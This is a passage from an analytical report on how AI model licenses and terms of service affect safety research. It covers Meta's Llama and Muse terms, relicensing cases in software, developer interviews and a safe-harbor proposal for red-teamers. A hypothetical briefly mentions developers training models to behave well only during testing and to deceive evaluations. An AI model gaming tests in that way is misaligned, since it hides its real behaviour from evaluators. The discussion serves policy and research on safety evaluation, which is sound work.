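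Henderson and Lemley mention that Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies. One went to GitHub over a program that downloaded the leaked files. Such notices work on a website whose owner wants to avoid a lawsuit, but they can't remove a file from thousands of home computers.

After the leak, the license mostly affected people who chose to respect it. The academics who built the chatbot Vicuna by training LLaMA further at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so that users had to obtain LLaMA themselves. Anyone with the leaked files could use those differences to reconstruct Vicuna. A researcher whom Meta had not approved could either not use the model or study a copy without permission, which would be awkward to admit in a paper.

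### The 700-million-user limit

Meta's Llama 2 license lets almost anyone use the model, including commercially. But a company must request a separate license if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release (Meta, 2023). Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the same limit, and Meta can refuse a request for any reason.

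Under the license, a company's number of users matters only when each version is released. If a company passes 700 million users one year after a version's release, it keeps its rights to that version but needs Meta's permission for the next one. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), the limit doesn't apply to a company that receives Llama as part of someone else's finished product.

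This term keeps the largest technology companies from building on Llama for free. Because it counts affiliates, it also applies to a ten-person interpretability team at Google, though not to a criminal acting alone. Google's researchers lose fairly little because they can study the company's own Gemma models, but they need Meta's permission to check whether a result from Gemma also holds in Llama.

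### Forbidden uses and exceptions by email

The acceptable use policy affects many more safety researchers, because some of its clauses cover ordinary tests. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to "interact with third party tools, models, or software designed to generate unlawful content". To test whether a malicious AI agent can talk a Llama agent into committing fraud, a team has to let the two interact. The clause has no exception for tests, though Meta probably had attackers in mind.

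According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, whatever certificates it holds, but may use it for work unrelated to operating the grid. A trial on a simulated grid is harder to classify. Nobody's power supply depends on it, but the company may be running it to decide whether Llama could manage a real grid.

Meta defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that misleads people or is meant to mislead them. If a researcher instructs Llama to lie to another program, no person is misled. But if researchers show Llama's false claims to volunteers to measure how persuasive the claims are, some volunteers will believe them, at least until the researchers explain the experiment.

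Researchers whose work the license forbids or doesn't clearly allow can email Meta, which considers requests case by case. BLOOM's license offers no such way to get permission. But the process also lets Meta decide who may test its models for dangerous behavior, and the FAQ gives no criteria or deadline for its decisions. A team that expects its results to embarrass Meta may not want to tell the company its plans.

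Under the Llama 3.2 license, Meta may end the agreement after any breach, even an accidental one, and the user must then delete the model. The license gives the user no time to correct the breach. The license also ends if the user sues anyone claiming that Llama infringes the user's rights. If a university's press sued Meta for training on its books, the university's laboratories might lose their right to study Llama.

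### Training on Llama's outputs

Meta originally forbade users to improve any other large language model with Llama 2 or its outputs. This hindered some safety work. For example, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, under the Llama 2 license in December 2023. Developers could use it to screen a chatbot's conversations but could not use its labels to train a filter based on a rival language model.

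The license text applies this ban to other large language models, while Meta's FAQ extends it to any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". A linear probe is an AI model in a loose sense but not a large language model, so a researcher who trained one on Llama 2's internal values complied with the license but perhaps not with the FAQ. The license should prevail because it is what users agreed to, though a cautious university lawyer might still follow the FAQ.

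Meta dropped the ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Tech Jack Solutions' *The Llama Open Source and Copyright Debate (2026)* (2026) still lists the ban as a term of the Llama license, but only the Llama 2 and 3 licenses include it. Dropping it probably helped safety researchers more than any other change Meta has made since Llama 2. A laboratory can now use a large Llama model to grade thousands of responses, then use the grades to train a different company's model to refuse dangerous requests.

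In return, anyone who distributes a model trained this way must begin its name with "Llama". The rule applies to any AI model that someone creates or improves with Llama, so it may also cover a published probe or sparse autoencoder. This is almost no burden for a researcher, but it would become a problem if another developer copied the rule, because the name of a filter trained on both companies' models could not begin with both required words.

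The Llama 3.1 license requires the name of any distributed model built on Llama 3.1 to begin with "Llama". DeepSeek built one of its small models on Llama 3.1 and named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Meta may have agreed to this, but if it did not, a well-known company broke a rule that anyone can check by reading the model's name.

People who distribute Llama or a product containing it must also display "Built with Llama" prominently. According to Meta, a mention in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article isn't prominent enough. Academics who release a modified Llama therefore can't just credit it in a footnote, as they normally would with other people's work.

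### The exclusion of European developers

In September 2024, Meta withheld the rights to Llama 3.2's multimodal models from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. They could still use the text-only models. Llama 4 has no text-only models, so the same exclusion covers every Llama 4 model, even for work that involves no images. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025), the documentation for one of these models, repeats the exclusion.

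Meta attributed the Llama 4 exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. This reason concerns Meta's own legal position, not what Europeans might do with the models.

The table applies the policy and Meta's explanations of it to Llama 4.

| Who | May they download and build on Llama 4? |
|---|---|
| A company based in Paris | No |
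| A researcher living in Paris, working independently | No |
| The same researcher, employed directly by a company based outside the EU | Yes, but only for that job |
| The Paris office of a U.S. company | Yes |
| A separate company in Paris that belongs to a U.S. company | No |
| A company based in Oslo | Yes, because Norway is not in the EU |
| A customer in Paris of a product that contains Llama 4 | No, but they may use the product |

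The exclusion's effect on universities is less clear, and the FAQ doesn't address it. The exclusion covers individuals and companies, and a public university in Munich is arguably neither. If so, the university could hold a license, and its employees could presumably use the model for their work, as employees of a non-EU company can. A student who isn't an employee would have a weaker argument for using it.

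Under the exception for end users, a U.S. company may sell a Llama 4 chatbot to a hospital in Paris, but a safety startup there may not download the model to find out why the chatbot gives dangerous answers. The startup could still buy access to the chatbot and send it test questions, which is enough for some evaluations, but it could not record the model's internal activations.

The exclusion may be hard to enforce in court because it only withholds permission. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a European who gets a copy from someone else and never accepts Meta's terms may not need permission, though a company with lawyers is unlikely to rely on that argument.

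### Whether Europeans can use Llama Guard

The exclusion matters even to Europeans who have no interest in Llama itself, because it appears to cover some versions of Llama Guard. It does not affect the text-only Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, because that model's license, Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, predates the exclusion.

Two later versions also examine images: Llama Guard 3 Vision, under the Llama 3.2 license, and Llama Guard 4, under the Llama 4 license. The Llama 4 policy excludes "any multimodal models included in Llama 4", without an exception for safety filters. The Llama 3.2 license defines Llama 3.2 to include the models and software that Meta distributes on its Llama download page, a definition broad enough to include a filter. Read literally, the terms deny both image filters to European developers. Meta could remove the doubt with one sentence in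 its FAQ, which does not mention Llama Guard.

Suppose a company in Madrid runs a chatbot on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and wants to block dangerous requests that users hide in photographs. It can't get a license to run Llama Guard 4, but a competitor in New York can, and may use it to protect customers in Madrid. The Spanish company has to find another filter or buy a finished product that contains Llama Guard from a company outside the EU. The restriction doesn't hinder people who want to misuse the chatbot, since they don't need a filter.

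### The Chinese and American militaries

Meta's acceptable use policy forbids military uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a military tool designed to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated the policy. It also said that a single, outdated American model mattered little given how much China was investing in AI.

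There was little else Meta could do, since a U.S. court order would be unlikely to stop a Chinese military institute.

Days later, Meta announced it was making Llama available to U.S. agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta presented this as support for American security and economic leadership. It exempted these users but kept the general ban.

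Using Llama to plan military operations can therefore violate the license in Beijing and be an approved use in Washington. Meta's ban did not stop the users in Beijing, and Meta chose not to apply it to those in Washington. The ban is most likely to have stopped people who followed the terms and lacked the influence to get an exception. For instance, a small company that wanted to test how safely Llama handles military decisions would have had to email Meta and wait for a reply.

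A developer may contribute to a restricted safety tool because its license bans weapons work, but the owner could later grant an exception that allows it. To prevent this, contributors would need a separate agreement that limits the owner's right to grant exceptions.

### The dispute over calling Llama open source

Meta has promoted Llama as open source since 2023. In July of that year, Stefano Maffulli, then the Open Source Initiative's executive director, complained that Meta was "polluting" the term. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Initiative objects that the user limit discriminates against certain groups and the acceptable use policy against certain fields. The later exclusion of Europeans discriminates against a group even more clearly.

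In November 2024, Widder, Whittaker and Myers West argued in *Nature* that companies were "openwashing" systems that are better understood as closed. Two months later, the Free Software Foundation judged that Llama 3.1's license is not a free software license.

In a July 2024 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open-source AI would prevent a few companies from concentrating power. When the Initiative published a definition of open-source AI that October, a Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed with it. Meta's FAQ, however, answers the question of whether Llama is open source by describing its license as "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse.

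The Open Source Initiative is right that the Llama license isn't open source under its long-standing definition. Meta's argument about concentrated power doesn't change that, because a license can spread power more widely than a closed service does and still not be open source. The user limit slightly helps Meta's argument, since it denies free use only to companies that already have enormous reach.

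The Initiative's new definition also requires detailed information about training data, which the Initiative says Meta doesn't provide. The lack of this information may hinder safety researchers more than the license terms do. Without it, they have trouble telling whether a model was trained on their test questions, or whether an unwanted behavior comes from particular documents. Removing the user limit and the list of forbidden uses would not help with either problem.

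### The terms of the Muse models

Meta releases its newer models, called Muse, on terms that vary with their abilities. The first, Muse Spark, came out about a year after Llama 4 without public weights. *Life After Llama* describes the release as a turn away from Meta's open-weight strategy.

Meta partly reversed course in August 2026 by releasing Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the license as Apache 2.0, which has no user limit, list of forbidden uses, naming rule or European exclusion. The model is also multimodal, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), so the company in Madrid could train it to screen photographs and sell the result. Building a good filter would still take data and skilled work, whereas Llama Guard's users get one already built.

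In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomes Apache 2.0 as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, agrees that it is a true open-source license but points out that Meta released only the weights, without the training data and code. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports her comments and a likely motive for the change, which is to win developers back from Chinese competitors. Meta may therefore have dropped Llama's restrictions more because of competition than because of three years of criticism.

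Meta did not extend these terms to its stronger models. In September it would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. Lambert (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*) considers it the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin.

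Muse Spark Open has a new license, the Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license's commercial terms as "limited" and states that they let "many developers" use the model for free. That implies some developers must pay or ask permission, as under Llama's user limit, but the announcement doesn't specify which.

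For many laboratories, the hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the license. Meta advertises that the model can run on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is far less hardware than a data center but more than most students have. Meta also argues that open weights help advance safety work across the field, and it gave this model extra safety training before release. Outside researchers can now test how easily someone could undo that training.

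Researchers can't look inside Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that Meta introduced a few days before Muse Spark Open and has kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons. Researchers who want to look inside a Meta model therefore have to study a weaker one and hope their findings carry over.

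Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the EU AI Act's open-source exemption rewards companies for opening weaker models and keeping the strongest ones closed. The argument fits Muse Glimmer best, because the exemption requires a free and open-source license and the commercial limits on Muse Spark Open may disqualify that model.

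## What happened when software companies adopted the Business Source License

Meta changed its license terms between Llama versions, so the effect of a license is hard to separate from the effect of a new model. Several software companies, by contrast, changed the license on a program that people already used and kept developing it, so researchers can compare the program's contributors, users and revenue before and after the change.

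These license changes are weak natural experiments because each company chose when to switch. Companies often switched under pressure from investors or large competitors, and that pressure might have affected their contributors and revenue even if they had kept their old licenses.

| Software | New license | From | Each version opens after | Best-known fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxScale | Business Source License | 2016 | Four years (since 2017) | None as prominent as those below |
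| CockroachDB | Business Source License | June 2019 | Three years | Same |
| Sentry | Business Source License | November 2019 | Three years | Same |
| Elasticsearch | Elastic License or Server Side Public License | February 2021 | No date | OpenSearch |
| Terraform | Business Source License | August 2023 | Four years | OpenTofu |
| Redis | Redis's own license or Server Side Public License | March 2024 | No date | Valkey |

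A fork is a separate version of a program that other people develop from a copy of its code.

### MaxScale, CockroachDB and Sentry

MariaDB was the first to adopt the license, for MaxScale, which directs traffic between applications and their databases. The first versions with a four-year delay before becoming open source were released in 2017 and reached the end of that delay in 2021. The database CockroachDB adopted the license on June 4, 2019, and Sentry did so on November 6 of that year. Both named Apache 2.0 as the license that would apply after the delay.

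Schoen and colleagues found that most projects that moved to the Business Source License were databases, and suggest their developers may have copied one another. Some developers doubted that an open-source license would discourage rivals to their hosted database services.

Sentry later shortened its delay to two years by switching to its Functional Source License. Cockroach Labs, which makes CockroachDB, announced a new enterprise license in August 2024. The analyst firm RedMonk responded with an article that opens "Another day, another rug pull". "Rug pull" is a common complaint when an owner withdraws open terms after people have come to depend on the software. The versions that Cockroach Labs had already published under the Business Source License still become open source on schedule, but releasing one version under that license doesn't commit an owner to opening later ones.

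### HashiCorp and OpenTofu

Companies use HashiCorp's Terraform to set up and manage cloud servers from written instructions. On August 10, 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform and almost all its other software from the Mozilla Public License, an open-source license, to the Business Source License. The company wanted more control over how other companies made money from its code.

More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto against HashiCorp's switch to the Business Source License, according to *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026). HashiCorp did not reverse the decision. On September 5, less than four weeks after the switch, a group of users launched OpenTofu, a fork of the open-source code, under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software projects.

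According to Schoen and colleagues, the founders complained that Terraform's open-source license had encouraged people to build their careers and their companies' systems around the software, and that users couldn't be confident about which uses HashiCorp would consider competitive.

In April 2024 HashiCorp sent OpenTofu a cease-and-desist letter accusing a developer of copying restricted Terraform code to build a feature called the "removed" block. OpenTofu's *Our Response to Hashicorp's Cease and Desist Letter* denies this and states that the code came from an older, open-source version, which HashiCorp seems to have copied too. In a reply that OpenTofu (2024) published, the project's lawyer wrote that every contributor has to certify that any earlier work they build on has a suitable open-source license, and that reviewers have rejected contributions that didn't meet the project's copyright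 standards.

This is one side's account, but it shows a drawback of forking a program whose new code stays public. OpenTofu's developers can read the code for every new Terraform feature, so they have to be able to show that they didn't copy it.

### Elastic and Redis

Elastic and Redis restricted their software without promising to open it later. Elastic let users choose between its own license and the Server Side Public License, which the database company MongoDB had introduced in 2018. That second license lets a company offer the software as a service, but may require the company to disclose its own proprietary code. Many companies would rather buy a commercial license, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024).

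Elastic announced that it was restricting cloud providers that sold its software as a service "without contributing back". Amazon responded in April 2021 with OpenSearch, a fork of the last Apache-licensed version.

Redis, a database that many websites use to retrieve data quickly, had a permissive BSD license until March 20, 2024. The company had said in a 2018 blog post that this would never change. Eight days after the license changed, existing Redis contributors launched a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation, with public support from their employers.

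Elastic and Redis both later added the open-source Affero GPL as another option, Elastic in August 2024, about three and a half years after its switch, and Redis in May 2025, after 13 months. Their newest code therefore became open source before a four-year delay would have opened even the first restricted version. But users could not have planned on this, and it did not end the forks.

MongoDB's license change did not lead to a fork. Amazon sells DocumentDB, a MongoDB-compatible service, so a large competitor can sometimes do without the restricted code.

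### Contributors

The most detailed comparison is *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025), from CHAOSS, a project that develops ways to measure the health of open-source communities. It examines who wrote the code for Elasticsearch, Terraform, Redis and their forks. *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) adds a full year of data for Valkey. The table combines data from both papers. A commit is a recorded change to the code, and the counts of people exclude anyone with fewer than five commits.

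| Original project | Outside contributors before the switch | After the switch | The fork's first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Very few. Elastic's employees made over 95% of line changes | Same | Amazon's employees added most of the code |
| Terraform | Two, with very few changes | Two, with very few changes | 31 people at 11 companies, none of them from Terraform |
| Redis | About a dozen, with almost twice as many commits as Redis's employees | None in the first six months | 52 people at 13 companies, 22 of them from Redis |

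Redis lost its regular outside contributors, while Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost none to begin with. The loss at Redis also has a commercial explanation, since many of those contributors worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, which sell cloud services and had their own reasons to support a fork. An academic who contributes to a safety tool might react differently.

Two other studies found smaller effects. Koch's master's thesis, *Switching from Open Source to Cloud Protection License* (2023), examined projects from MongoDB, Elastic and Redis. Koch plotted monthly commits, reported problems, and the number of people joining and leaving, then looked for changes around the date of each switch. The results varied by project, except that the owner's employees consistently wrote a growing share of the code. Koch finished a year before Redis changed the license on its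 main database, so the thesis doesn't cover the departures in the table.

*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026) compares activity in four projects, including MongoDB and Terraform, in the year before and the year after each changed its license. Activity was mostly stable or slightly lower after the change, and the most active outside contributors did not leave in large numbers. The researchers suggest that a switch may stall a community's growth. Employees already made most of the commits in all four projects, so the findings are weak evidence about a tool that depends on outside contributors.

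CHAOSS has the opposite problem because it studied only projects with successful forks. Schoen and colleagues had the impression that most forks of newly restricted software attract little attention, so the best-known examples are a poor basis for expecting every license change to produce a fork as successful as Valkey. CHAOSS is also a Linux Foundation project, and the foundation now hosts or oversees all three forks, but CHAOSS's counts come from public records that others can check.

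### Users and revenue

There is less evidence about users. As a rough proxy, Foster used the number of people who had starred each project on GitHub and the number who had made their own copy. By this measure, people use both the originals and the forks, and the originals have lost some users. The loss was more pronounced for Terraform and Redis, whose forks began under a foundation, than for Elasticsearch. But stars are an unreliable measure of use, since people can star a program they never run, and a company running it on thousands of machines may not have starred it.

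The companies hoped the new licenses would make them more money. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) looked at MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, a data-processing company that changed some of its licenses in 2018. Revenue kept rising after the changes, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose greatly, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell.

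RedMonk points out that other business decisions and the wider market affected these figures, and that nobody knows how the companies would have done under their old licenses. Revenue might have slowed without the change, in which case the license helped. Confluent went public after its switch, so it has no public figures from before it. Three of the four companies were also RedMonk's clients, though the finding is unfavorable to them.

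The company Buoyant reported a much clearer gain without changing a license. Its employees maintain Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a large application. In February 2024 Buoyant began reserving ready-to-run stable releases for customers, while the source code stayed open. Eight months later it announced that its recurring revenue had doubled and it had become profitable. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that some customers will pay for convenience even if the code is free.

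### Lawsuits and conversions

No company is publicly known to have sued anyone for breaching the Business Source License. HashiCorp's dispute with OpenTofu, the closest known case, was about copying code rather than prohibited production use. Companies may have settled other disputes privately, since a user who receives a warning can buy a commercial license.

Lawsuits over other software licenses show what an owner might expect from suing. Heise's *Possible precedent* reports that Neo4j, whose ban on selling its software led to the ruling on the Affero GPL, had sued a company that offered a fork of its database, and won in 2021. The defendant was easy to see, with a name, a product and customers. Even a suit against a visible user can take a long time to have any effect. Meeker's *Open (Source) for Business* describes a distributor of AI-related Python packages that tried to stop the aircraft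 maker Airbus from using its product. In January 2026 the distributor failed to win an order against Airbus, which could keep using the packages until the trial.

Software has converted to open-source licenses as promised, including MaxScale in 2024 and Materialize in November 2026. Versions of CockroachDB and Sentry began reaching their conversion dates in 2022. Owners can't cancel these conversions the way Redis abandoned its 2018 statement.

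Terraform will be a bigger test. No version released under the Business Source License has to become open source before August 2027. By then OpenTofu's developers will have spent almost four years writing their own features, so they may have little use for Terraform code from 2023.

### What carries over to safety tools

The owner of an AI safety tool can have the same **control of the code** as these companies, provided that it has the right to set new license terms. HashiCorp has required outside contributors to sign an agreement since at least 2019, and a bot checks that they have signed before their code can be added. Projects without such control can take years to change their license. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, began to put new contributions under the Apache license in 2019 and had almost, but not completely, finished moving the older code in November 2026,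 according to *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* (Hall, 2026).

A team with an MIT-licensed tool can move to stricter terms more easily, because the license lets it include other people's existing contributions in the stricter version, as OpenAI could with Promptfoo. The team would still want an agreement with later contributors, because without one it might have no right to sell exceptions for their code or to relicense it on the change date.

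These agreements can deter people. Foster and Germonprez advise organizations worried about sudden changes to consider projects that don't use them, and to prefer projects under neutral foundations whose maintainers work for several employers. A safety team that asks contributors to sign may therefore lose some of them before it restricts anything.

A program's owner has more influence if the program is expensive to replace. Terraform and Redis were expensive to replace, but when their owners changed the licenses, rivals already had a complete open-source copy of each and had to pay only for maintenance and new features. Rivals would have the same advantage with any safety tool first released under the MIT license. If a tool is restricted from its first release, no such copy exists, although users may be able to rewrite the tool with an AI model.

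Database licenses and licenses for AI safety research software differ mainly in whom they target. Database companies wanted to stop a few large cloud providers from selling their software as a service, which the providers have to advertise to make money. In ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon and Google"*, a Redis representative describes a major US company that discovered it had used Redis for years while paying Google for it. Redis knew which competitor had the customer. Someone who uses an interpretability tool to weaken a model's safeguards doesn't need customers and may never tell anyone.

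Cloud providers also need the latest version, because their customers expect security fixes and new features for years. A person who misuses a safety tool may need it for only a week, so if last year's version works on the model they have, restricting this year's version won't stop them.

Vague license terms might matter more for safety tools than they did for Terraform. Terraform's users worried about whether they were competing with HashiCorp, but many could see that they sold nothing similar. A company would find it harder to decide whether its work was "safety research".

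### An evaluation framework that leaves MIT

Suppose a nonprofit lab maintains a widely used framework for testing whether AI models behave dangerously. Version 3.0 has an MIT license. The lab worries that companies sell evaluations based on its work without paying, and that some developers use the tests to train models that behave well only during testing.

On April 1, 2027, the lab publishes version 3.1 under the Business Source License, with a two-year delay before it becomes open source. Its additional use grant allows all production use except selling evaluations. A group of users objects and forks version 3.0.

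| User | May they use version 3.1 for free? | What they probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells evaluations | No | Helps pay for the fork |
| AI company testing its own models | Yes | Uses 3.1 if its lawyers approve the grant, or the fork if they don't |
| University group | Yes | Uses whichever version other researchers use |
| Developer training a model to deceive the tests | Yes, unless they also sell evaluations | Uses any version |

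The license addresses the lab's first worry but not its second. The developer doesn't need the fork, because version 3.1's license allows the project. If a stricter license had forbidden it, the developer could still have used version 3.0, which stays under the MIT license permanently.

Whether the fork lasts depends largely on who worked on the framework before the split. If outsiders wrote many of its tests, as is common for shared test collections, the fork could start with experienced people, as Valkey did. If the lab's staff wrote nearly everything, the evaluation companies would have to learn the code first. OpenTofu's developers managed this, but employees of one company, Spacelift, made more than half of the changes in the first year. A small market for AI evaluations might not include a company that would contribute that much.

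The lab could copy improvements from the fork into its restricted version, but the fork would not be able to copy code from version 3.1 until April 1, 2029.

This would cause a problem that database users don't have. Suppose both teams discover that version 3.0 sometimes counts a refusal as a dangerous answer. The lab fixes the grading in version 3.1, and the fork's developers write their own correction. On the same 500 answers, the lab's version now finds 20 dangerous ones and the fork finds 30. Two companies whose models behave identically could then report rates of 4% and 6%, and someone comparing the reports might conclude that the second model is more dangerous.

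The teams could avoid this by agreeing on a shared description of how to grade answers, since copyright doesn't protect the method. But they would have to cooperate just after splitting up over a license.

The lab could also address its two worries separately. It could leave the framework under MIT and charge for tested releases, support or a hosted service, much as Buoyant charges for packaged releases and the evaluation platforms Langfuse and LangWatch charge for extra features. It could keep some new tests private so that developers can't train on them. The companies that sell evaluations would still get the framework for free but would have less reason to fork it.

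## What developers and researchers say about restrictions

Software companies that adopted the Business Source License mostly wanted to protect their revenue. AI developers who chose behavioral-use licenses have given interviewers other reasons. Researchers who work under restrictive terms have described their experiences to colleagues and to the U.S. government. These accounts are better evidence of people's motives than of their behavior.

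### Why four developers chose behavioral-use licenses

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four AI researchers and software developers for about 30 minutes each. All four had released a project under a behavioral-use license in the previous two years. The projects included language models, code-writing models, and software for robotics and computer vision.

All four wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. They also found that ordinary open-source licenses didn't fit. One said that Apache 2.0 was not written for machine learning, and another said that open-source licenses did not suit datasets. A roboticist wanted to forbid the destruction of people and property, which other licenses did not mention.

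Developers also found it difficult to change a license. One said their team lacked the expertise and resources for licensing. Another had decided against modifying an open-source license because users would struggle to tell the modified version from the original. The developers thought a template would help, perhaps one that builds a license from ticked boxes.

The interviewers asked what the restrictions would achieve, but their summary of the answers includes no enforcement plan and no prediction that the license would stop anyone. The closest answer is one developer's remark that people need to think about how to use models responsibly. This suggests that some developers use a license partly to state a norm.

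McDuff and colleagues, who favor behavioral-use licenses, interviewed four people, all of whom had adopted one. That is too few to represent the thousands who have used these licenses, and a developer who had considered one and rejected it might have had more to say about enforcement.

### A deepfake project under the GPL

Developers who use an open-source license can also worry about misuse. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. The interviewees included developers, moderators and users. The researchers chose the project because its leaders had publicly opposed uses such as pornography made without the subject's consent.

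The project's leaders felt they had little power over users. One said that being free software means there are no restrictions, "And we can't do anything about that." But the leaders had chosen the GPL themselves when they rewrote an earlier program, and Widder and colleagues point out that the leader quoted here helped make that choice and did not mention it. They agree that the choice had become practically irreversible, because changing the license would need the consent of many anonymous contributors.

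The table compares the leaders' views of several measures with what they reported doing.

| Measure | What leaders thought | What they reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| A more restrictive license | The GPL made it impossible | Kept the GPL |
| A filter that blocks pornography | Users would remove it or move to a fork with no ethical rules | Did not add one |
| A public statement of acceptable uses | They could not force anyone to follow it | Published one |
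| Refusing technical support | The best control they had | Banned people who asked for help with forbidden uses |
| Acting on crash reports that revealed pornographic use | They could not stop the use | One leader ignored the content and used the reports to fix bugs |

The last row shows that intentions and conduct can differ. The leader opposed the use and had evidence of it, but valued the bug reports more. If this leader had owned a program with a behavioral-use license, the same reports would have revealed possible violations, and the leader might still have ignored them.

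One participant disagreed with the leaders about filters. He thought many people who wanted to make harmful videos knew little about programming, so a filter would stop them even if skilled programmers could remove it. A license clause doesn't create this obstacle, because someone who ignores it can still run the program.

Refusing support has the same advantage as a filter, but only if users need help. The deepfake program was hard to set up. Users of a well-documented interpretability library might never ask its developers for help, especially if an AI model can explain how to use it.

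Pressure from companies that the project depended on had a clearer effect. Google had removed the project from search results, and GitHub had put the project's page behind a login. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. The project also adopted a code of conduct for contributors, which GitHub required before it would remove the login. These measures changed how the project presented itself, but the interviews do not show whether they reduced the number of harmful videos.

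Widder and colleagues caution that self-reports may be a poor guide to what people do, and that open-source communities differ. Developers of safety tools may be more willing to restrict use than people who joined a project committed to free software. But a moderator of the deepfake project feared that giving up its open-source status would "kill the project" by reducing unpaid help, and many safety tools also depend on unpaid help.

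### Researchers who fear losing their accounts

The terms of hosted AI services list forbidden uses much like those in behavioral-use licenses, and the provider can enforce them by closing an account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this discourages independent safety research. Henderson, a coauthor, and Lemley later questioned whether courts would enforce such terms.

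Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI models. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest, but withheld most details to protect people's identities. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, suspended the most accounts. It repeatedly closed the account of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its images copied existing films and other works. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

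According to Longpre and colleagues, the fear of suspension affects research in several ways:

- Some researchers wait to see whether others get into trouble before starting similar work.
- Some test milder attacks, or study text when images might reveal a more serious problem.
- Some share their findings only with close contacts, so fewer people can check the results or fix the flaw.

Other people could in principle verify a suspension. It is harder to establish how the terms affect researchers who were not suspended, because that requires knowing what they would have done under different terms. Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect because it consists of people who went ahead with safety research. It leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely, so it could understate the problem. But people who had trouble with a company may also have been more likely to join the discussions,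 which could make the problem look larger than it is.

The paper reports an impression that most of this research used either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's models were powerful and widely used, and the company often enforced its rules loosely. Llama attracted researchers because they could download it and attack it on their own computers without risking an account. Llama's license also listed forbidden uses, so these researchers seem to have worried more about losing access than about the text of the terms. This is an impression, and the paper does not count how many researchers chose a model for this reason.

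### A safe harbor for testing

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies voluntarily offer researchers two safe harbors, one legal and one technical. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting flaws, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbor, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to offer appeals, and to restore accounts it closed by mistake.

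In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or looking at private data, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Suppose a student is testing whether a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm. She has to ask for them, which the terms forbid, and may lose the account she needs for her thesis. Under the proposal, she could report the results to the company and appeal a suspension. Someone who wanted the instructions for another purpose could also claim to be doing research, but would have no report to show.

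Longpre and colleagues propose that companies judge researchers by their conduct, regardless of who they are. They argue that a company should not have the sole power to decide whether someone acted in good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time. They also suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Each organization would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them.

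A behavioral-use license such as BLOOM's could include a similar exception. It could allow people to generate medical advice for testing if they showed it to no patients and reported serious flaws to BigScience. An outsider can check a report and its date more easily than a researcher's purpose. But the exception would not distinguish safety research from capability research.

In response to an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope unclear. Several other companies already protected traditional security research, such as work on unauthorized access to accounts, but not jailbreaking or testing for hate speech.

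A company's promise cannot protect researchers from criminal charges, and in certain countries generating some kinds of images is illegal even for testing. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to protect researchers too.

### The request for an exemption from U.S. law

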